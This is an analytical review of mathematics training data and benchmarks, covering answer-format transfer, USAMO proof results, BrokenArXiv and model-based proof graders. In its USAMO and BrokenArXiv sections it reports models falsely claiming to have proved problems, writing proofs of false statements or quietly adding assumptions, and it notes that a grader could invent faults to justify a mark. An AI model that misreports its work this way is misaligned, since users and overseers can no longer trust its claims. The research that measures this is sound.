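PrincipiaBench takes its problems from the benchmarks RealMath, SuperGPQA, Physics and ARB. Every answer must be a mathematical object. GPT-OSS-120B screened the problems, and people inspected the ones that remained.

The rules exclude proofs. They also exclude problems with several parts, partly because the team would have had to decide how to give partial credit. The benchmark tests a kind of answer that most training sets lack, but it omits two of the kinds of problem that dataset builders remove most often, so a high score is little evidence of how well a model handles either.

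The introduction gives the benchmark's size as 2,558 problems, but the description of how the team built it gives a starting count of 2,286 and 128 removals, which leaves 2,158. The overall score weights the four sources equally, although they seem to differ greatly in size. Nearly all the ARB scores are multiples of 1/376, which suggests that ARB contributes 47 problems, each attempted eight times. If so, about 2% of the problems determine a quarter of the overall score.

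The SuperGPQA problems were originally multiple choice, so Aggarwal and colleagues could compare scores with and without the options. Removing the options lowered o3's score from 69.10 to 57.19, a drop of 11.9 points, and Qwen3-235B's from 69.33 to 53.74, a drop of 15.6 points. The paper reports smaller drops, to 62.90 and 55.58, but those two scores are averages over all of PrincipiaBench, whereas 57.19 and 53.74 are the results table's scores for the SuperGPQA problems alone.

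Part of each drop occurs because the models can no longer guess among the options. If o3 could solve 57.19% of the problems unaided and guessed at random among ten options on the rest, it would score 61.5% with the options. Such guessing would explain about a third of the drop for both models. The rest could come from no longer being able to eliminate options, work backwards from them, or use them to tell what kind of answer is expected.

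The last of these seems important in the paper's main example. The problem describes a finite group of 2×2 matrices, each of which leaves some non-zero vector unchanged, and asks for the average of their traces (the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries). Without the options, Qwen3-235B answered 1, which is right unless every matrix is the identity, when the average is 2. The expected answer is the sum of the traces divided by the number of matrices, which restates the definition of an average and doesn't use the condition about vectors. A solver could recognise that formula in a list without solving anything, but would be unlikely to offer it unprompted.

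### Why multiple choice did worst

The multiple-choice model had the lowest score of the three on every test, including the multiple-choice tests, where it trailed the others by 11 to 14 points. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that it learned to rely on the options instead of deriving an answer.

If that were the main reason, removing the options should hurt this model most, but on the SuperGPQA problems it hurt this model least, both in points and as a share of its score. Its score fell by 6.9 points, compared with 11.6 for the model trained on mathematical objects and 15.8 for the one trained on numbers.

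Another possibility is that the wrong options in the training questions were too easy to dismiss. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) used general-knowledge questions to test the effect of weak options. They cut each question down to the correct option and one wrong one, either the wrong option a reference model had picked most often or the one it had picked least often.

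Training with the strongest wrong options gave better results than training with the weakest, even though a random guess succeeds half the time with either kind. On a test with ten options, Qwen2-7B scored 46.98% after training with the strongest wrong options and 39.87% after training with the weakest. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.22% and 49.36%, respectively. With weak options, the models soon answered many training questions correctly every time, and their solutions got shorter. The wrong options in the Principia questions could also be too weak, but nobody has measured their strength.

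Principia's three sets also contain different problems, so differences in their results may not come from answer format alone. Experiments that keep the questions and remove only the options find much smaller effects. Guo, Ge and colleagues trained on medical exam questions, and removing the options changed the average score from 40.89 to 40.83 for Qwen2-7B and from 49.45 to 50.46 for Llama-3.1-8B. Writing better wrong options instead raised the scores to 42.62 and 51.90.

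*Nemotron-CrossThink* (2025) reports a similar test on a blend of mathematics and general questions. Removing the options raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall average from 55.66 to 56.87 and its average on two mathematics tests from 68.50 to 70.80. But on another blend, the trivial change of asking the model for only the letter of its chosen option, instead of the letter and the text, raised the overall average about as much, from 53.30 to 54.50. The reward came from exact string matching, so longer answers gave the model more ways to be marked wrong.

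These results somewhat support rewording multiple-choice questions, as Big-Math did, because rewording preserves the question and seems to do little harm. They don't support the idea that a 50% guessing rate makes a question useless for training.

### Mixing formats

A dataset builder would normally restore a missing format by adding it to the existing problems. Aggarwal and colleagues tried this by training on two or three formats at once. They also trained a separate model on each format and averaged the models' weights (weight merging). The table shows the average over all eight test results.

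| Formats | One model trained on all of them | Merged models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical objects and numbers | 29.92 | 33.23 |
| All three | 28.39 | 31.95 |

For comparison, training on mathematical objects alone gave 31.80 and training on numbers alone gave 31.19. Adding numerical problems to the mathematical objects in a single run therefore made the model slightly worse overall and lowered its score on all eight tests, so more variety in the answers did not help by itself.

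Merging helped, but the comparison is uneven because a merged model draws on two or three full training runs. Averaging the weights of separate runs might help even if they all used the same format. Merging two models trained on numerical answers would test this, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. It also misreports the merged model's PrincipiaBench average as 29.97, when the scores on the four sources average 30.72.

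### Comparisons between whole datasets

The claim of much stronger transfer comes from comparing models trained on Principia with models trained on DeepScaleR, whose answers are mostly numbers, and WebInstruct-Verified, whose answers include some simple mathematical objects. The Principia models improved more on the validation problems during training and usually finished with higher test scores.

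Several of the published scores are unreliable. In the main results table, the DeepScaleR row for Qwen3-4B-Base combines figures from two runs that used different checkers. Its PrincipiaBench average is listed as 27.42, but the scores beside it average 24.87. For OctoThinker-8B, another base model, the DeepScaleR and WebInstruct-Verified rows are identical to two decimal places on six of the eight tests. Two separate training runs would almost never match this closely, so at least one row is probably a copying mistake.

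A fairer comparison uses the runs from the checker experiment in which GPT-OSS-120B graded both datasets. The paper's scores for DeepScaleR on PrincipiaBench average 26.42, although the paper again gives the average as 27.42. Principia's average is 29.66, which is 3.2 points higher than 26.42. Training on the synthetic problems with numerical answers gives 27.34. By these figures, about 0.9 points of the difference come from replacing competition problems with synthetic ones, and 2.3 come from changing the answer format.

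Comparing datasets directly can't separate these effects, because much else differs:

- **Topics.** Principia's problems follow research subject headings in mathematics and physics, which are close to what PrincipiaBench tests. DeepScaleR has competition mathematics.
- **Repetition.** A run of 256,000 problems goes through Principia about once but repeats DeepScaleR's 40,000 problems about six times.
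- **Labels.** People wrote DeepScaleR's problems and answers. GPT-OSS-120B wrote Principia's, so training on them may pass on some of that model's knowledge.
- **Checker.** A rule-based checker is adequate for DeepScaleR but ruins training on Principia, so the result depends on which checker the researchers choose.

A comparison with an older model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, fits the pattern of the format experiment. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Base on mathematics problems with mostly short answers. It scored 21.20 on PrincipiaBench, while the same base model trained on Principia scored 22.87. On AIME 2024, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored higher, with 17.19 against 15.52. These gaps are also small, and the two models had different training settings.

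### Training on answers that are hard to verify

Two other experiments vary how hard the answers are to verify. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao and colleagues drew all their training problems from one dataset, OpenMathReasoning. They trained on 2,000 easy-to-verify problems, 2,000 hard-to-verify problems, or 1,000 of each. They also used five kinds of reward, which shows whether the result depends on the grader.

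The table gives Qwen3-4B-Base's average on two hard-to-verify tests, HardVerify-Math and a selection from TextBookReasoning.

| Reward | Easy-to-verify data | Mixed data | Hard-to-verify data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 54.6 | 54.0 | 53.7 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.1 | 58.9 | 54.2 |
| General-verifier | 58.4 | 59.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as checker | 62.5 | 63.3 | 54.5 |
| Hybrid | 66.3 | 64.1 | 56.5 |

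Training on hard-to-verify answers gave the worst results even on tests with hard-to-verify answers. Replacing half the easy-to-verify problems with hard-to-verify ones led to small gains under three of the rewards and small losses under the other two.

With the rule-based checker, the model averaged 58.3 on four tests with easy-to-verify answers after training on easy-to-verify data, and 47.4 after training on hard-to-verify data. The second score is slightly below the model's 48.2 before reinforcement learning. The paper's text mistakenly presents 47.4 as the average on the hard-to-verify tests.

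The hybrid reward combines the rule-based checker with the reward model's scores. On hard-to-verify data, solutions that the checker accepts receive a reward between 0.9 and 1.1, and those it rejects receive one between −0.1 and 0.1. The reward model's score determines the order within each range. The model being trained can therefore still learn when the checker rejects every solution, but a correct solution that the checker rejects always receives a lower reward than any solution it accepts.

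These results are difficult to interpret because of how the team chose the hard-to-verify problems. They generated a solution to each problem and labeled the problem hard to verify if the rule-based checker rejected the answer. Like a solve-rate filter, this method doesn't separate correct answers that are hard to compare from wrong ones. Suppose the generating model solves 70% of the problems and the checker rejects a tenth of its correct answers. The hard-to-verify pool then contains 30% of the problems because the answer was wrong and 7% because the checker failed, so only about a fifth of the pool is hard to verify in the intended sense. The experiment may therefore measure the effect of training on difficult problems more than the effect of answer format.

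Training on hard-to-verify data can also give better results than training on easy-to-verify data. Tao and colleagues found a slight advantage on both kinds of test when they used OctoThinker-8B as the base model with the hybrid reward. Aggarwal and colleagues found a clearer advantage in a second experiment, which trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 problems of one kind or the other from the same dataset. The scores are averages over five competitions with easy-to-verify answers, and the model scored 35.20 before this training.

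| Reward | Easy-to-verify data | Hard-to-verify data |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 39.63 | 35.67 |
| Trained judge model | 40.87 | 43.24 |

Training on the hard-to-verify problems gave almost no improvement when Math-Verify graded the answers, but it gave the best result in the table when the judge model did. This matches the checker experiment on Principia, where the less common answers were worth training on only if the grader could handle them.

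However, the judge model does more than compare answers. It has 32 billion parameters and receives the whole solution as well as the reference answer, so it can penalise faulty steps. The team also trained it on hard-to-verify problems, using solutions written by the model it would later grade. Any of these differences could explain its advantage.

Difficulty may also explain part of the result, because the team used the selection method of Tao and colleagues. Unlike Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-1.7B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so it may have had little left to learn from easier problems.

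### Formats these experiments left out

None of these experiments added proof problems to the training data. Tao and colleagues used only problems with an extracted final answer, and Principia requires a single mathematical object as the answer. The experiments also left out multi-part questions and construction problems graded by checking a property. They measure transfer between types of answers that a grader can compare with a reference, such as from numbers to matrices. Transfer from final answers to written arguments could be much weaker.

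*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) rewards formally checked proofs, but for logic puzzles rather than mathematics. Its ablations remove parts of the training method but don't vary the mix of problems.

Experiments that combined easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify answers used equal numbers of each, so we can't tell from the results whether a small share of unusual formats would be enough. The models trained in the mathematics comparisons had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models might transfer more between formats or less.

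A cleaner test would use versions of the same problem that require different kinds of answers. For example, a researcher could rewrite the factorial series problem from Big-Math to require the limit, a formula for the sum, or a proof of that formula. The mathematics would stay almost the same, which would remove the differences in topic, and matching the versions by how often the starting model solves them would remove most of the differences in difficulty. The proof version would still need a different grader.

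## Proof writing compared with final-answer scores

Since the training experiments left out proofs, much of the evidence that final-answer training skews models comes from exam results. Researchers test a trained model on a proof contest and compare its score with its scores on final-answer contests. In early 2025 the proof and final-answer scores were far apart. By 2026 the best models did well on both, while others with good final-answer scores still lost about half the marks on proofs.

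### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six proof problems, each worth seven points. Students qualify through earlier contests, including AIME. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) started testing models on the 2025 problems within hours of their release, which left no time for the problems to enter training data. They eventually tested 11 models, each with four attempts per problem. They prompted the models to include every step and warned them that stating the result wasn't enough.

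All four graders had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or had reached the last stage of selection for one. The USAMO publishes no marking scheme, so the graders wrote their own from forum solutions they had checked. Two graders marked each problem independently and gave partial credit. The first batch of solutions was anonymous, but the graders had some idea which models wrote the later ones.

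DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok 3 each averaged 2.0 points out of 42, or 4.8%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model, had scored 77.9% on AIME 2024. Only one of the 168 solutions from the seven weakest models earned full marks.

*Beyond Benchmarks*, from an overlapping team, reports that the best model released before the contest scored just below 5%. Petrov and colleagues also count Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, as available before the problems became public. Its version label is dated 25 March and the contest was also in March, so the papers disagree over a matter of days. The highest score, 30%, came from an updated R1 that DeepSeek released in May.

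For each failed solution, the graders recorded the first serious error and sorted it into one of four classes.

| Class | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | A fallacy or an unjustified leap | Claude 3.7 proved a claim for one index and applied it to all of them |
| Assumption | An unproven or false starting point | o3-mini took a point to lie outside a circle |
| Creativity | The wrong strategy from the start | o3-mini argued that the wrong player wins a game |
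| Algebra or arithmetic | A miscalculation | DeepSeek-R1 computed a sum as 1,894,391 when it is 3,395,016 |

The most common errors were logical. Almost all of the models' attempts also included a claim to have solved the problem. The notable exceptions were two attempts by OpenAI's o3, which instead included a statement that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution.

### Signs of final-answer training

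A low score on a hard contest doesn't by itself implicate the training data. USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so the gap between the two contests mixes difficulty with format. One of the 2025 problems gets around this, because it has a final answer as well as a proof. The task is to find every positive integer k for which

(C(n, 0)^k + C(n, 1)^k + … + C(n, n)^k) / (n + 1)

is a whole number for all positive integers n.

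The answer is every even k. The case n = 2 is enough to rule out odd k, because (2 + 2^k)/3 is not an integer when k is odd. A solver who tries a few even values can guess that they all work. The hard part is proving this for every n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on the problem.

In one attempt, the model QwQ correctly concluded that the answer was all even numbers. It then boxed only the number 2, reasoning that "the problem requires a boxed answer" and that this is usually the smallest solution. Neither the problem nor the prompt had mentioned a box. Many other models also boxed answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro once boxed an entire proof. Petrov and colleagues blame this on reinforcement learning that bases its reward on a boxed answer.

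They also found that models often checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general. Google's Flash-Thinking, for example, had to prove something about all polynomials of a certain kind, but it worked out one example, with roots 1, 2, 3 and so on, and applied the conclusion to the rest. One would expect this habit from training that rewards only the answer.

The boxes are more convincing evidence, because a model would be unlikely to box the result of a proof unless its training had rewarded boxes. They show that the training left a habit of presentation, but not how much of the missing 95% the training caused. Generalising from examples is weaker evidence, since students who have never trained for a boxed answer do it too.

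Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a competing interpretation, in which models such as o3-mini already had much of what these proofs required and needed only minor improvements. By May 2025, Google's Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated medium-hard. In July, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems, enough for a gold medal.

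Some of the improvement needed no retraining. When the MathArena team tested public models on the same IMO, each model made 32 attempts at a problem and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and the winner was submitted. The team told Epoch AI that this raised scores significantly. If a model can write a sound proof in some attempts and recognize it, its low score on single attempts partly reflects how rarely it writes one. Final-answer training could still cause this, because it rewards a sound proof no more than flawed reasoning that reaches the same answer.

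### Scores in 2026

The MathArena team repeated the exercise with the 2026 USAMO. A jury of three language models graded each solution against a marking scheme that people had revised, and the team then reviewed the grades by hand. The table compares the results, in percentages, with scores on final-answer contests, ArXivMath (research questions that also have final answers) and BrokenArXiv.

| Model | Weights | Final-answer contests | ArXivMath | USAMO 2026 | BrokenArXiv |
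|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 92.3 | 74.1 | 98.2 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 82.3 | 67.0 | 95.2 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | 85.8 | 66.4 | 74.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 78.3 | 58.0 | 47.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Open | 76.1 | 59.8 | 60.7 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 72.5 | 56.2 | 51.2 | 13.7 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Open | 66.1 | 45.0 | 44.6 | 9.2 |

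Final-answer and proof scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.84 across the seven models, but models with similar final-answer scores can differ widely on proofs. GPT-5.4 is only 4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on final answers but 48 points ahead on proofs. Gemini beats GPT-5.4 on final answers but trails it by 21 points on proofs.

The size of the gap between a single model's proof and final-answer scores means little. GPT-5.4 scores higher on proofs, partly because the final-answer tests include Apex, a set of problems chosen because leading models of 2025 couldn't solve them. GPT-5.5 gets 97% on AIME and 80% on Apex.

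These final-answer tests were filtered in much the same way as the training sets. The MathArena team dropped some problems from another contest because they required a proof or a construction, and it converted some proof problems into final-answer candidates for Apex. For a model trained on final-answer data, the problem format therefore resembles the training data in the first two columns of scores but not in the third.

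Small differences on the USAMO are unreliable too. Six problems with four attempts each make 24 solutions, so the confidence-interval formula in *Beyond Benchmarks* gives a margin of about 20 percentage points either way for a score near 50%. DeepSeek-v4-Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 by less than the value of one problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that its proof contests are too small to rank models and can only track the field as a whole.

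On that larger scale, scores rose from below 5% to 98% in a year. The two contests had different problems, but a difference in difficulty could hardly explain so large a rise.

Scores for newer models come from weaker sources. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* lists 36 out of 42, or 86%, for MiniMax M3, a figure that the model's developer reported and nobody has verified. For final-answer benchmarks, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 100% on AIME 2026 and 81% on Apex. The perfect AIME score is a good reason to stop using AIME to compare leading models, but these final-answer scores don't show whether Opus 4.8 writes better proofs than Opus 4.6.

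Olympiad proofs are also a narrow sample of proof writing. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes how paid experts met for two days to grade AI solutions to problems much harder than olympiad ones. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to fix, and some answers were borderline.

### Proofs of false statements

In BrokenArXiv, each model receives a false statement adapted from a recent paper and is told to try to prove it. The model does well if it refuses. For example, the true result might be that 2 is the largest constant C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b, and the altered version might replace 2 with 3.

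- A model that presents a proof of the altered version gets 0 points.
- A model that quietly adds an assumption, such as b being at least 7 times a, and proves that instead gets 1.
- A model that points out that a = b = 1 is a counterexample gets 2, and so does one that admits it can't find a proof.

A model loses a point if its repaired statement still contradicts the true result. Another language model scores the responses, which is easier than grading proofs because any claim to have proved the original wording must be wrong.

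GPT-5.5 scored 71.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.7%, while the other five models in the table scored below 20%. One possible cause is that final-answer training doesn't reward questioning the problem or admitting failure to solve it, but there are at least two other explanations.

One possible explanation is that models attempt the proof because developers train them to do what users ask. To test this, the MathArena team gave three models both the true and the false versions of 56 statements and asked which were true. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rejected 60.7% of the false statements, compared with a score of 13.8% on the same statements when told to prove them. The figures aren't directly comparable, since random guessing would reject half, but Gemini was evidently better at identifying false statements than its attempted proofs suggested.

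The other explanation is that the models can't tell that the statements are false. This fits Step 3.5 Flash, which accepted 52.7% of the true statements and rejected only 41.1% of the false ones, no better than guessing. In *BrokenMath* (2025), an earlier test with a similar design, models were more likely to accept a false premise when they struggled to solve the original problem. But missing the error doesn't explain why a model claims to have a proof, since even a weak model could get full marks on BrokenArXiv by saying that it had none.

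Ability doesn't fully explain the BrokenArXiv scores of stronger models either. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the USAMO score rose by 3 points and ArXivMath by 7, while BrokenArXiv rose by 34. Claude Opus 4.6 beats Step 3.5 Flash on every other test in the table but scores lower on BrokenArXiv. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.5 specifically to resist false premises, but the scores aren't enough to confirm it.

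Some models did better, without any retraining, when they could criticise and revise their proofs. With up to three attempts, Gemini's score on the 56 false statements rose from 13.8% to 34.8% and Step 3.5 Flash's from 7.1% to 27.8%. GLM 5.1 barely improved. When models failed, they usually tried to fix the proof instead of checking whether the statement was true.

In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on 3,026 true statements from research papers, each paired with a corrupted version. The model earned a reward of 1 for correctly labeling a statement "True" or "False". Big-Math's filters delete true-or-false questions like these.

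Before training, the model labeled 38.5% of true statements and 38.0% of false ones as false, so its verdicts carried no information. After training, it labeled 51.5% of true statements and 79.0% of false ones as false. It had learned to tell the two apart to some extent, but it also rejected more true statements than before. Its AIME 2026 score fell from 69.2% to 65.0%, a difference that could easily be chance with 30 problems.

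On BrokenArXiv, the result depended on the instructions. When the model was asked to disprove each statement, its score rose from 40.4% to 86.9%, but Cheng and colleagues discount much of this gain because every statement was false and the model had become more likely to call statements false. When it was asked to prove each statement, its score rose only from 14.6% to 19.5%, which could be due to chance.

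Better judgement about which statements are true therefore did little to stop the model from trying to prove false ones. The model may simply have been following the instruction to write a proof, or it may have failed to transfer the skill, since it had practised labelling statements but not proving them. If the skill failed to transfer, dataset builders who want models to refuse to prove false statements may need training problems that ask for such proofs and reward refusal.

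### Open and closed models

*Beyond Benchmarks* reports that open models lag further behind closed ones on tasks without a final answer. The lack of proofs in open datasets may be holding open models back. Averaging the seven models in the table by group gives this explanation some support at first.

| Test | All four closed models | Closed, without OpenAI | Three open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer contests | 84.7 | 82.1 | 71.6 |
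| ArXivMath | 66.4 | 62.2 | 53.7 |
| USAMO 2026 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 52.2 |
| BrokenArXiv | 32.5 | 10.4 | 12.4 |

The closed models lead by about 13 points on each of the two final-answer tests (the contests and ArXivMath), 27 on the USAMO and 20 on BrokenArXiv. Without OpenAI's two models, the lead is 10 points on the contests and about 9 on both ArXivMath and the USAMO, and the closed models fall slightly behind on BrokenArXiv. Among these seven models, the extra gap on proofs is therefore between OpenAI's models and the other five, which include closed models from Google and Anthropic, so open datasets can't be the only explanation for a low proof score.

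A company can release a model's weights without publishing the problems used to train it, and the comparison includes no training data for any of the seven models. DeepSeek-v4-Pro's 60.7% could reflect training on a dataset much like Big-Math or on one full of proofs.

Closed laboratories disclose even less. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who attributes the 2025 gold medal to something other than a "narrow, task-specific methodology". This leaves open whether the model trained on proofs, so its score could mean either that proof training works or that skills can transfer from other tasks. These explanations have opposite implications for dataset builders.

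Model size and test-time methods also differ. The open model DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam, a proof contest for undergraduates, using the multi-step procedure from DeepSeekMath-V2. The contest's own graders marked its solutions, and the score would have placed it among the top three human entrants. In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 out of 42 on the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold cutoff. Cline ran that test in its own software, so the result needs independent confirmation, but the graders didn't know which model had written each proof.

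These comparisons suggest that single-answer tests could miss harm done by leaving proofs out of open datasets, though they can't show whether there is any harm or how much. The training experiments on answer format measured success mostly with AIME and other single-answer tests. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would score nearly the same on such tests, so a dataset could make a model much worse at writing proofs without its builder noticing.

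## Training on proofs with model graders

Training can include proof problems if the reward doesn't depend on a stored answer. The reward usually comes from a proof grader, a language model that scores written proofs, often using a marking scheme for each problem. The rest of the training loop stays the same.

A marking scheme for the problem about Turbo the snail might give three points for proving that 1/2 works and four for proving that nothing larger does. In the earlier group of eight solutions, the complete one would then score 7, the one that assumes nothing larger works would score 3, and the six wrong ones would score 0. GRPO would turn these scores into advantages of +2.41, +0.73 and −0.52, whereas the final-answer reward gave the first two solutions +1.73 each.

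Grading the proof itself also removes the shortcuts that appear when a dataset builder converts a proof problem into a question with a final answer. *Proof-RM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an undergraduate with modest contest experience could answer many such questions without a complete proof. The student reached 84% accuracy on IneqMath within a one-minute limit by trying special values, and 40% on MathConstruct within 15 minutes by considering simple cases.

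### QED-Nano, stage by stage

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs in ordinary language and released the data and code. They kept about 5,000 problems from the Art of Problem Solving forum and a collection of olympiad problems, two kinds of source that Big-Math also used. Big-Math's proof filter matched about 35,000 problems in its own versions of these sources, so most of the proof problems it excluded are probably still unused.

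Their filters are nearly the opposite of Big-Math's. They dropped problems whose solutions were very short or purely computational, along with problems that had images, came from easier contests or gave away the answer. A small language model, GPT-5-Nano, then flagged doubtful problem statements and reference proofs with large gaps.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point marking scheme for each problem. The scheme for one problem about a sequence gives one point for an inequality, four for showing that the sequence is bounded and two for showing that it is periodic. It also lists claims that earn no points and a flaw that limits the score to five.

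The grader was GPT-OSS-20B, which is fast enough to grade about a thousand proofs per training step. Qu and colleagues chose it by measuring how well it reproduced human score differences between solutions to the same problem, since raising all of a problem's scores equally doesn't affect GRPO. On 438 human-graded solutions, its relative scores were off by an average of 1.21 points with a strict prompt and 1.56 with a simple one.

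An average error of 1.21 points is weak evidence that a grader is accurate. If one proof in eight deserves 7 and the others deserve 0, a grader that gave all eight the same mark could have an average error of only 1.53. The team also tested graders on problems from the training set, where GPT-OSS-120B did hardly any better than the smaller model, but that test compared their marks with Gemini 3 Pro's rather than with human marks.

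The first training stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example proofs. The examples came from DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing model with 685 billion parameters. The team collected 7,500 of its proofs for 4,300 problems and deliberately kept incorrect ones, from which the model might still learn something about writing proofs.

According to an appendix, however, training on 4,300 proofs, one per problem, gave better results than training on all 7,500, and the reinforcement learning started from the model trained on the smaller set. The appendix describes the 4,300 proofs as correct. That would mean DeepSeekMath-V2 had solved every problem at least once, so "correct" may refer only to the structure of the output.

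As a side effect of fine-tuning, the model often wrote hundreds of thousands of tokens, especially when its proof was failing, even though no training example was longer than 45,000. It repeated itself or rambled until it reached its length limit.

In the reinforcement learning stage, each step used 64 problems with 16 proofs per problem. The team removed problems that the base model never solved or solved at least 70% of the time. To handle long arguments, the model worked in segments, summarizing each one and continuing from the summary. The table shows its percentage scores on two proof benchmarks and on IMO-AnswerBench, which has olympiad-level problems with final answers.

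| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With repeated attempts at test time | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

Fine-tuning accounts for nearly all the improvement on IMO-ProofBench, where reinforcement learning added only half a point. On ProofBench, fine-tuning added 13.8 points and reinforcement learning added 11.6. Imitating a strong prover therefore improved this model's proofs more than the grader's rewards did, although the rewards clearly helped on ProofBench. In the last row, the model gets no further training. Instead, it writes several proofs, uses them to write new ones and picks a winner by knockout, which takes about 22 times as many tokens.

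Gemini 3 Pro wrote the marking schemes for training and also graded both proof benchmarks, so some of the improvement could come from learning to write proofs that Gemini scores highly.

### Graders trained for the job

QED-Nano's grader was a general-purpose model. DeepSeek instead trained a verifier to assess proofs, and added a meta-verifier to check the verifier's assessments. A verifier rewarded only for giving the right mark could justify a low mark by inventing a fault, much as a solver can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Qu and colleagues point out that DeepSeek released neither its training data nor its reward functions, and that its process needed human judgement at several stages. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 57.9% on IMO-ProofBench and 60.6% on ProofBench, close to QED-Nano's scores with repeated attempts.

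Yang and colleagues focused on getting enough labelled proofs to train a grader. They started with contest problems and human-written proofs, including students' scripts. They then used four language models to produce more proofs by rephrasing existing ones, writing new ones from scratch, or filling in steps that the team had hidden. The last method tends to produce subtle errors that resemble human ones.

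Three language models then gave a total of five verdicts on each proof, and the team kept only proofs on which all five agreed. People checked samples from every combination of problem source, method and generating model. If they agreed with the models less often than a set threshold, which rose to 90% for the largest sample, the team discarded the whole combination. The process took about 100 hours of work and left 20,904 labelled proofs. A combination could pass with a tenth of its labels wrong, so the grader learned from somewhat noisy data.

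The grader was itself trained on a true-or-false task, so it was sometimes rewarded for reaching the right verdict through careless or incoherent reasoning. This eventually caused the model to collapse into repetitive text. The team stopped this by having another language model reject incoherent reasoning, whatever the verdict.

On a test set labelled by people, the trained graders with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters judged 76.8%, 79.0% and 82.4% of proofs correctly. The untrained versions scored about 72% and GPT-5-mini 74.6%. Despite its overall accuracy, the trained 8-billion-parameter grader rejected only about 56–62% of wrong proofs, depending on the type of error. Yang and colleagues used their grader to pick the best of several proofs, and it did this better than the untrained version. They did not use it to train a prover.

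The Principia paper's method, RLLM, trains a language model as a reward model that compares candidate solutions. Comparison suits GRPO, which uses only how a solution ranks against the others in its group. In the earlier experiment on hard-to-verify answers, Qwen3-1.7B scored higher when trained with this judge than with Math-Verify. However, the judge had a reference answer for every problem, so the result is only indirect evidence about proofs.

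### Comparing graders with people

The MathArena team reviewed the 2026 USAMO solutions by hand, which allows a direct comparison between model graders and people. The table shows the percentage scores each grader gave three of the models.

| Model that wrote the proofs | People | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
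| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.1 |

As a grader, GPT-5.4 gave almost exactly the same total scores as human graders. Gemini graded GPT-5.4's nearly perfect proofs accurately but gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 19.1 points more than the human graders did, restoring more than a third of the points they had deducted. A test on mostly correct proofs would have missed this leniency. The leniency also reduced the gap between GPT-5.4's and Claude's scores from 48 points to 29, and a training algorithm depends on such gaps between good and bad proofs.

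The comparison probably overstates how well the judges did. The reviewers could read the judges' explanations while marking. On the two geometry problems, where many proofs ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the three judges had together found every relevant error. Any error that all three missed would then have gone unpenalized in the human score too.

The judges also had better marking schemes than automatic grading normally provides. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the schemes Gemini wrote were inadequate for several problems, and that the team substantially revised most of them. Small flaws in wording often misled the judges. Qu and colleagues generated their schemes by the same general method.

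*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) aims to make long proofs easier to grade. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, then checks each module separately. In one olympiad solution, an early result established that a set S can't contain both d and −d, but a later lemma relied on the stronger claim that all the non-zero members of S have the same sign. When the early result and the lemma were isolated from the rest of the proof, the checker detected the unjustified step.

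The team tested the method on 100 arXiv papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later acknowledged. It found more of these errors than a model that read each paper whole. Even after eight attempts per paper, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors. Both raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, although some of these may have identified real mistakes that the authors never mentioned. An objection counted as a match if it pointed to the right location, such as the faulty lemma, so a checker could get credit for the wrong objection.

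By contrast, both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps in AI-written solutions to contest problems. Research papers are therefore much harder to grade than contest proofs, at least for GPT-5.4 mini, the model used in both tests.

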